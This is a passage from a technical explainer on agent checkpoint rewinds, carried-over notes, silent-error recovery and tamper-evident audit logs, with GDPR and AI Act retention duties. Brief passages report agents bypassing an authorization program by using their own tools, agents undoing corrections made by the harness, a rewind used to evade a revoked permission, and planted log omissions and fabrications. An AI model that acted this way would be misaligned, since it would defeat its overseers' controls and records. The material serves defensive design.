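- **When to review.** The agent can ask to go back and give a reason, but a reviewer decides whether to allow it. The reviewer also checks the run on its own schedule.
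- **Where to return.** The model first chooses a range of steps that probably contains the cause. It then compares short descriptions of the checkpoints in that range and picks one.
- **What to keep.** The model writes notes about the abandoned steps. The harness stores them outside the checkpoint, so the rewind doesn't remove them.

At each review, the reviewer gives the run an urgency score ρ between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps until the next review:

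L = 4 + 4(1 − ρ)

A score of 0.75, for example, leads to another review after five steps.

They tested the method on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks in text form, with DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback and no notes | 67.9% |
| Rollback only | 69.4% |
| Notes only | 70.5% |
| Rollback and notes | 76.8% |

Rollback alone added 1.5 percentage points, and notes alone added 2.6. Those gains are four and seven of the 271 tasks, so chance could explain either one. Rollback and notes together added 8.9 points, or about 24 tasks.

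An earlier method, GA-Rollback, completed only 53.5 per cent of the tasks with the same model, far fewer than the plain agent, which never rewinds. GA-Rollback rewound about three times per task, while Rollback-Induced Reflection rewound about once. With a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, GA-Rollback completed 72.3 per cent, slightly more than the plain agent's 70.1 per cent.

The tests with Qwen3.8-27B also show how much the choice of checkpoint matters. Agents that kept notes but never went back completed 75.6 per cent of the tasks. The figure fell to 71.6 per cent when the harness always returned them to the beginning, and to 72.0 per cent when the model picked a checkpoint without first choosing a range. Only agents that chose a range and then a checkpoint did better than those that never went back, completing 79.7 per cent. Yu and colleagues prove that allowing a return to any checkpoint can't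 lower the best achievable success rate, but the proof assumes an ideal choice each time.

The reviewer mainly looks for a lack of progress, such as repeated actions or steps that reveal nothing new, and is instructed to let the agent continue by default. The accounts agent appeared to make steady progress from step 13 to step 47, so the reviewer would probably have let it continue.

### AgentRewind and its partial versions

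In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to rewind and which checkpoint to return to. One tool lists earlier checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each, and another rewinds to the chosen one. The rewind tool requires a note, which the harness adds to the restored context along with the notes from any earlier rewinds.

Zhuang and colleagues tested it on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements, using GPT-5.4. They also removed one part at a time:

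| Version | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Never goes back | 62.2% |
| Starts again from the beginning, with notes | 78.0% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without notes | 51.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than never going back. Without file restoration, the agent's context no longer matches its workspace. The version without notes probably did worse because the agent loses both the mistake and the test feedback that revealed it, while an agent that never goes back still has that feedback in its context.

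In Yu and colleagues' test, rewinding the acting agent without notes was not harmful, but the reviewer still had the notes and decided when and where to return. AgentRewind leaves those decisions to the agent and does not limit the number of rewinds.

Restoring the files but not the context gained only about three assignments over never going back. Dokme and colleagues saw a related problem when their harness corrected an agent's error before letting the agent continue. In 20 of 180 runs, the agent undid the correction at least once.

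A well-placed rewind can undo a mistake without losing the work done before it. In one assignment, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately damaged ones. A wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite those six with valid images. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started over recovered the originals but lost its repairs each time, and it failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the catalogue step, kept both the repairs and the original files, and completed the assignment.

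The benchmark suits this approach because many of its tasks involve operations that the usual tools can't undo, such as overwriting a source file. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Zhuang and colleagues did not design, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent, a gain of about four of the 89 tasks. Starting again with notes instead lowered it to 70.8 per cent.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had ended after the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row, and made two copies of each. Both copies received a message about the repeated failure and a request to try something different. Agents that could rewind completed 30 per cent of the runs, compared with 8 per cent for agents that could only continue.

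### Errors that nobody reports

In these AgentRewind tests, whenever an agent submits its work, the benchmark checks it and describes the first requirement it doesn't meet. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on such outside checks to recognize a stalled run. The accounts agent lacks this help, since nothing reports an error before step 48.

Dokme and colleagues studied errors of this silent kind. They collected 129 that agents had made in simulated tasks such as phone support and banking, and had 12 models continue from the state just after each one. The agents could not rewind, so they had to repair the damage with their ordinary tools. A full recovery meant correcting the error without causing other damage, completing the task and, in tasks with a simulated user in the conversation, telling the user about the error. The table shows how often that happened with different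 amounts of help:

| Help given to the agent | GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 15% | 2% |
| The location of the wrong action | 16% | 2% |
| A description of the error and a repair plan | 27% | 5% |

These rates include 15 errors that the available tools could not repair and 57 that may not have been repairable. GPT-6.1 Sol was also tested on only 75 of the errors. Still, telling agents which action was wrong barely helped them recover. That information is far more useful to a harness with checkpoints, because the harness can restore the state before that action without a repair plan. The results also suggest that a note carried back should say what to do differently, although a rewound agent has an easier task because its files are already restored.

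A harness could have a second model watch for silent errors, but false alarms waste work. Shen and colleagues calculated what would happen if a harness abandoned a run and started afresh whenever an AI judge reported a mistake. The expected success rate, 44 per cent without restarts, fell by 3 to 8 percentage points depending on the judge. The newest judges would have stopped most of the successful runs too. Restarting once the measured chance of success had fallen far enough raised the rate to 57 per cent, but measuring that chance took hundreds of continuations per run. A rewind of a few steps would waste less work than a full restart, so more false alarms would be acceptable in a harness that rewinds.

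### Notes that bring the error back

Notes can carry an error past the rewind, because a model writes them from a record that contains the error. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, an agent in a simulated house had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it first picked up a hand towel. It could hold only one object, so every later attempt to pick something up failed with the message "Nothing happens". The model blamed the objects and came to write in the notes that the agent couldn't pick up the cloth. The fourth rewind returned to a point before the agent had taken the towel, so its hand was free, but the notes still contained the claim about the cloth. The agent took the towel again and eventually ran out of steps.

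In another example, the agent's recipe was to mix paper with red paint. After a command to pick up the paper failed, the notes suggested that the agent had used the wrong name or command. Over 14 rewinds, the agent tried 39 times to look at the paper or pick it up, and never tried to mix anything. Most of the checkpoints were reasonable, but the agent kept returning to the same idea because of the notes.

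To limit such problems, Yu and colleagues divide the notes into four parts: the goal, what the agent has learned about its environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the latest attempt failed. None of them describes the present state, which comes only from the restored checkpoint. The model's instructions require it to give the conditions under which something failed, and forbid sweeping claims, such as that an object doesn't exist anywhere. The agent should recheck any observation that depended on an action the rewind has undone. Each rewind replaces the previous explanation of failure, so explanations don't pile up.

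For the accounts agent, a rewind from step 48 to just before step 12 would affect statements from the abandoned branch in different ways:

| Statement | Status after the rewind | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A later clause in the contract sets all amounts in Canadian dollars | True | Keep, with a reference to event 23 |
| The first attempt overlooked that clause | True, as history | Keep |
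| The payment spreadsheet is finished | No longer true | Leave out |
| The supplier bills in US dollars | Never true | Leave out |
| The supplier has received an email with the wrong total | Still true | Keep |

The reference to event 23 lets the agent reread the clause instead of trusting a summary, which is useful because the diagnosis may be wrong. If the agent had decided at step 48 that the invoice was mistaken, it would have left the restored agent a note to expect US dollars.

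The email is easy to overlook because the agent might record it as an earlier attempt's achievement and then assume the rewind reversed it along with the spreadsheet. The harness should report the email from the event log instead of relying on the model's notes.

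## Removing bad context while keeping an audit trail

The notes the accounts agent carries back can leave out "US dollars", but the phrase is still in the event log. Event 24 contains the misreading, and many of the next 73 events repeat it or build on it. Whoever restarts the agent wants this text out of the model's context, but the person who has to explain the wrong email to the supplier wants to keep it.

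Other text may have to be deleted entirely. Suppose the company is in the EU, and the contract in event 23 includes the home address of the supplier's sales manager, who later asks the company to erase the address. Suppose also that a command at step 17 printed the password for the company's bank account, so event 35 contains it.

### Hiding, withdrawing and destroying

A harness *hides* an event by having the fold skip it, which keeps it out of the context but leaves the log entry unchanged. The harness *withdraws* an event by appending a new one that marks the old one as wrong and gives the reason. It *destroys* an event's content by making the text unreadable for everyone, though a trace of the event may remain.

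| Need | Hide | Withdraw | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep "US dollars" out of the model's context | Yes, on the new branch | Only if the harness also filters out withdrawn events | Yes |
| Explain the email in event 62 | Yes | Yes, with the cause noted | No |
| Erase the home address in event 23 | No | No | Yes, if no copies survive |
| Remove the password in event 35 | No | No | Yes, but change the password first |

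The company should change the password first because the harness has already sent it to the model provider 31 times, in every prompt from step 18 to step 48.

Hiding an event affects only one branch, so if someone later forks the agent from event 40 to reuse some of its work, the wrong currency returns to the context. A withdrawal of event 24 applies wherever the event appears, so the harness can warn that person. Bookkeepers similarly cancel a wrong entry with a new one instead of erasing it. In ESAA, according to dos Santos Filho, a completed task can't become unfinished again, and a defect leads to an issue report and a separate correction.

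### Logging the rewind itself

The accounts agent's rewind is event 98. For the fold, "rewind to event 23" is enough, but an investigator needs more:

| Field | Value in event 98 |
|---|---|
| Ordered by | Staff member 4417 |
| Time | 2 March 2026, 09:21:50 |
| Reason | Event 24 misread the contract's currency; the invoice in event 97 revealed it |
| From and to | Event 97 to event 23 |
| Also restored | Files as of step 11; long-term memory as of just before event 27 |
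| Still in effect | The email in event 62 |

The harness should write this entry when the rewind happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites similar general advice that people should not have to reconstruct audit records at the end of a job. The recorded reason may turn out to be wrong, but it shows what the staff member believed at the time.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a logging system that also stores the question a person saw before approving an action. For a rewind, that record would show whether the staff member knew the email would stay sent. They recommend a digital signature that ties the approval to the specific action.

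When an agent orders its own rewind, as it can in AgentRewind, the audit entry should identify the agent as the one that ordered it. Ding and colleagues list rollback as a new target for attackers. An attacker who could trigger a rewind might, for example, return an agent to a point before its user revoked a permission.

When a tool cuts the log instead, event 62 disappears, so the company can't tell whether someone forged the email the supplier received. It also can't count how often the agent makes mistakes, or check whether the person who ordered the rewind had a good reason. ChronoMem deletes later versions, which leaves the same gap in the history of long-term memory.

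### How hidden text gets back to the agent

An agent can still find an event left out of its context if the harness lets it search its own log, as some do. On the new branch, a search for the supplier's currency could return the note from event 24, which matches the query better than a clause deep in the contract. The search should therefore cover only the current branch by default, and it should label any withdrawn entries it returns.

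A filter in the search tool can't hide removed entries from an agent that can open the log file directly. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested two agent runtimes with a separate program that was supposed to authorize sensitive actions. When the runtimes' own file and command tools were left on, the model used those and never called the program. The log is therefore safer in storage that the agent has no permission to read.

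Summaries are harder to filter because they may repeat the error in different words. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording, at each compaction, which identifiers and fixed constraints the summary kept or dropped, along with a pointer to the full text. The harness can use these pointers to find and regenerate every summary that covers a withdrawn event. Long-term memory needs the separate repairs described earlier.

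An investigation can also spread the error. If the company asks another agent to find out what went wrong, that agent has to read "US dollars" many times, so it should not be able to write to the memory that the accounts agent uses.

### Hash chains

"Append-only" is a rule that the harness follows, and someone with access to the storage could still edit an old entry. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable by including each entry's predecessor in its hash:

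hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is the stored entry, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone changes event 24 to "Canadian dollars" to hide the mistake, h₂₄ and every later hash change. An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at event 24.

Cutting off the end of a hash chain causes no mismatch. If a tool deletes events 24 to 97, the first 23 entries still verify, and new entries can continue from h₂₃. Someone who controls all the storage can also edit event 24 and recompute the hashes from there on. To detect either change, the auditor needs an original hash from event 24 or later that was kept outside that storage, such as one the company sends out every evening.

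Bindschaedler and colleagues' system combines the hashes of a batch of events into one 32-byte value, which reveals nothing about the events' content, and publishes it on a public blockchain. With batches of 100, publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. The researchers consider this worthwhile mainly when two organizations are in dispute and haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. For internal audits, they recommend a hash chain in write-once storage.

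In tests on artificial workloads, the full system detected every edited, deleted, reordered or forked log, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. For the accounts agent's first 97 events, that comes to about 5 milliseconds and 50 KB.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The mail server's records could serve as the outside log for the accounts agent's email.

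Events can also go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that when several programs wrote to one ledger at the same time, the ledger silently lost 9.66 per cent of records with two writers and 31.32 per cent with eight. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system avoids this by sending all entries through a single writer.

### Destroying the text of one event

If the company simply blanked out the contract in event 23, h₂₃ would no longer match, and an auditor couldn't distinguish a lawful erasure from a cover-up. Encryption solves this if the harness prepares for it when it writes the event:

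1. The harness creates a random key, k₂₃, and encrypts the contract text, p₂₃. The result is the ciphertext c₂₃ = Enc(k₂₃, p₂₃).
2. It stores the ciphertext and the key in separate places, both outside the log.
3. It writes the log entry e₂₃, which contains the order number, the time, the type of event and H(c₂₃), the hash of the ciphertext.
4. It computes h₂₃ = H(h₂₂ ‖ e₂₃), and event 24 continues the chain from there.

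When the sales manager's request arrives, the harness appends an event that records who approved the erasure and why. It then deletes k₂₃. Nobody can read the contract text any more, but the ciphertext and its hash haven't changed, so the whole chain still verifies. The harness can delete the ciphertext as well, because verifying the chain requires only H(c₂₃). Kodathala's system similarly clears the encrypted content and keeps the row in the log.

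The chain should use the hash of the ciphertext, not of the original text. Anyone who has the hash of a short text can guess the text and check the guess. For the memory entry "this supplier bills in US dollars", trying about 180 currencies would be enough. The hash of a ciphertext can't confirm a guess without the key. (Some common encryption methods let a dishonest operator prepare one ciphertext that opens to different texts under different keys. Adding a hash of the key to the entry prevents this.)

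The key also has to be random. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, which they designed for selective disclosure, instead computes its keys from a master secret:

Kₜ = HKDF(master, batch t)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event i)

If a company uses HKDF, a standard key-derivation function, to derive each event's encryption key from a master secret, it can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the master secret can compute the key again. Separate random keys avoid this problem, and the keys for 97 events take up only about 3 KB.

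### Gaps in the replay and copies elsewhere

Once k₂₃ is gone, the fold has no contract to add at event 23, so a rewind to that point produces a context without the currency clause. The agent could reopen the contract from the company's files, but that is a new tool call and may return an amended version. An investigator can no longer show that the clause was in the context at step 12.

Encrypting the address with its own key would avoid this, since destroying that key would leave the clause readable. However, the harness would have to identify the address as personal data when it wrote the event, and it will sometimes fail to do so.

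Separate keys also prevent events from sharing one stored copy of a file. If the agent reads the same file five times, five keys produce five different ciphertexts, and the store has to keep them all. The harness can instead use one key per distinct file, and destroying that key erases the file from all five events.

The contract text may also survive outside the event's payload:

| Copy | Why destroying k₂₃ may not be enough |
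|---|---|
| Snapshot from step 25 | It contains the full context, including the contract |
| Summaries and memory entries | The model may have repeated the address in its own words |
| Search index | Its embeddings came from the original text |
| Backups | They may contain the text or the key |
| Model provider's logs | The harness sent the contract with all 37 calls from step 12 to step 48 |

A snapshot that still contains the erased data could fill the gap in the replay, but it would also defeat the erasure. If snapshots contain references to the encrypted payloads instead of copies, destroying the key makes the data unreadable there too. The key isn't gone until its last backup expires. The company has to delete any other copies separately and ask the provider to delete anything it has kept. Ding and colleagues describe forgetting in agent memory as an edit to what the agent can retrieve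 rather than a true erasure.

### What data-protection law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to erasure. A company must erase personal data "without undue delay" if, for example, it no longer needs the data for the original purpose, it processed the data unlawfully, or the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for processing it. A company may keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. There are also exceptions for free expression, public health, and archiving or research in the public interest.

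These exceptions apply only as far as keeping the data is necessary. Bookkeeping law may require the company to keep the contract in its accounts, but that doesn't automatically justify another copy of the manager's home address in an agent's log. The wrong currency is information about a company, so the manager has no right to have it erased. If the supplier were a self-employed person, the currency could be personal data.

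The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* apply the GDPR to shared logs that are very hard to alter. The board published a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. Parts of the guidelines don't cover a chain that one organization runs for itself, like the accounts agent's log, but the EDPB says the protective measures could be useful for any blockchain.

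According to the guidelines, technical impossibility is no excuse for breaking the GDPR, and a log's permanence doesn't justify keeping personal data permanently. The EDPB recommends storing the data outside the chain and leaving only proof that it existed, such as a keyed hash, on the chain. After the company erases the outside data, the remaining entry may mean nothing on its own, but people can still use it to verify the rest of the chain. The four steps above follow this pattern.

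The EDPB is more cautious about destroying only the key. It regards encrypted personal data as still personal, and points out that someone could read the data if the key has leaked or the encryption is later broken. Deleting the ciphertext along with the key is therefore safer.

People also have a right to have wrong data corrected. The EDPB accepts that a later entry cancelling an earlier one can sometimes satisfy this right, which supports withdrawing events. The unencrypted fields need care because a file name or staff number can identify someone. Event 98 contains personal data about staff member 4417.

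### Logging duties under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. Providers of these systems (Article 19) and organizations that use them (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Authorities can request access to a provider's logs under Article 21. The amended text of the Act is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

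Article 12 lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't explicitly require the full text of every prompt or a log that nobody can alter. Still, a tool could breach the six-month rule if it deletes events that belong to the required logs, whether by discarding the abandoned suffix during a rewind or by deleting its logs after 30 days.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) without changing the articles' wording. According to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and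 19 for some of those products if other product law offers equal protection.

The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order operators it supervises to retain data, so they need a way to pause automatic deletion. The GDPR still applies alongside the Act. An agent that plans supplier payments probably isn't high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants would be.

### Keeping everything or keeping little

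The main argument for keeping everything is that nobody knows in advance which entry will matter. The currency clause seemed no more important than the others in the contract until the invoice at step 48 showed that the agent had overlooked it. A full log can also clear someone of blame, for example by showing that the agent, not a clerk, introduced the wrong currency.

A company that keeps everything has to restrict who can read it. The agent needs only its current branch. Developers can often work with the order and types of events, without the text, and an auditor can receive the keys to the events under investigation. The person who can order a rewind should not be able to delete the record of it. However, Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that if a company is legally compelled to hand over the key to a batch, every event in that batch becomes readable.

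Storing less text is safer because text the company doesn't have can't leak or get back to the agent. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log that replaces sensitive values with hash commitments. Nobody can recover the original value from a hash commitment, but the commitment can later be used to confirm it. The company can then prove what a value was without keeping large amounts of personal data in the log.

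Many audit questions don't require the full text. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, looking up safety-rule decisions through structured fields returned only relevant results, while only about 1 in 77 results from a plain text search was relevant. Their system deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy, but for the accounts agent, that reasoning might be the best clue to why the model overlooked the clause.

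A hash can verify a copy of a text but can't recover a lost one, so it is enough only if the text is stored elsewhere. If the contract is in the company's archive, a hash and a pointer in the log are enough to prove which version the agent read. The model's output at step 12 exists only in the log, so the company has to keep the full text there.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends records made up mostly of identifiers, hashes and labels that point to content stored elsewhere. At 512 bytes each, a thousand records take about half a megabyte. But a rewind then depends on the archive. If someone replaces the contract with an amended version, the harness can detect the change from the hash but can't rebuild the original context.

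The company could also keep the full text until the yearly audit is finished and then destroy most of the keys. If it kept event 98 readable, an auditor could still find out years later who rewound the agent, from which point to which, and why. The auditor would also know that an email had gone out between those points, but could no longer read it in the log.
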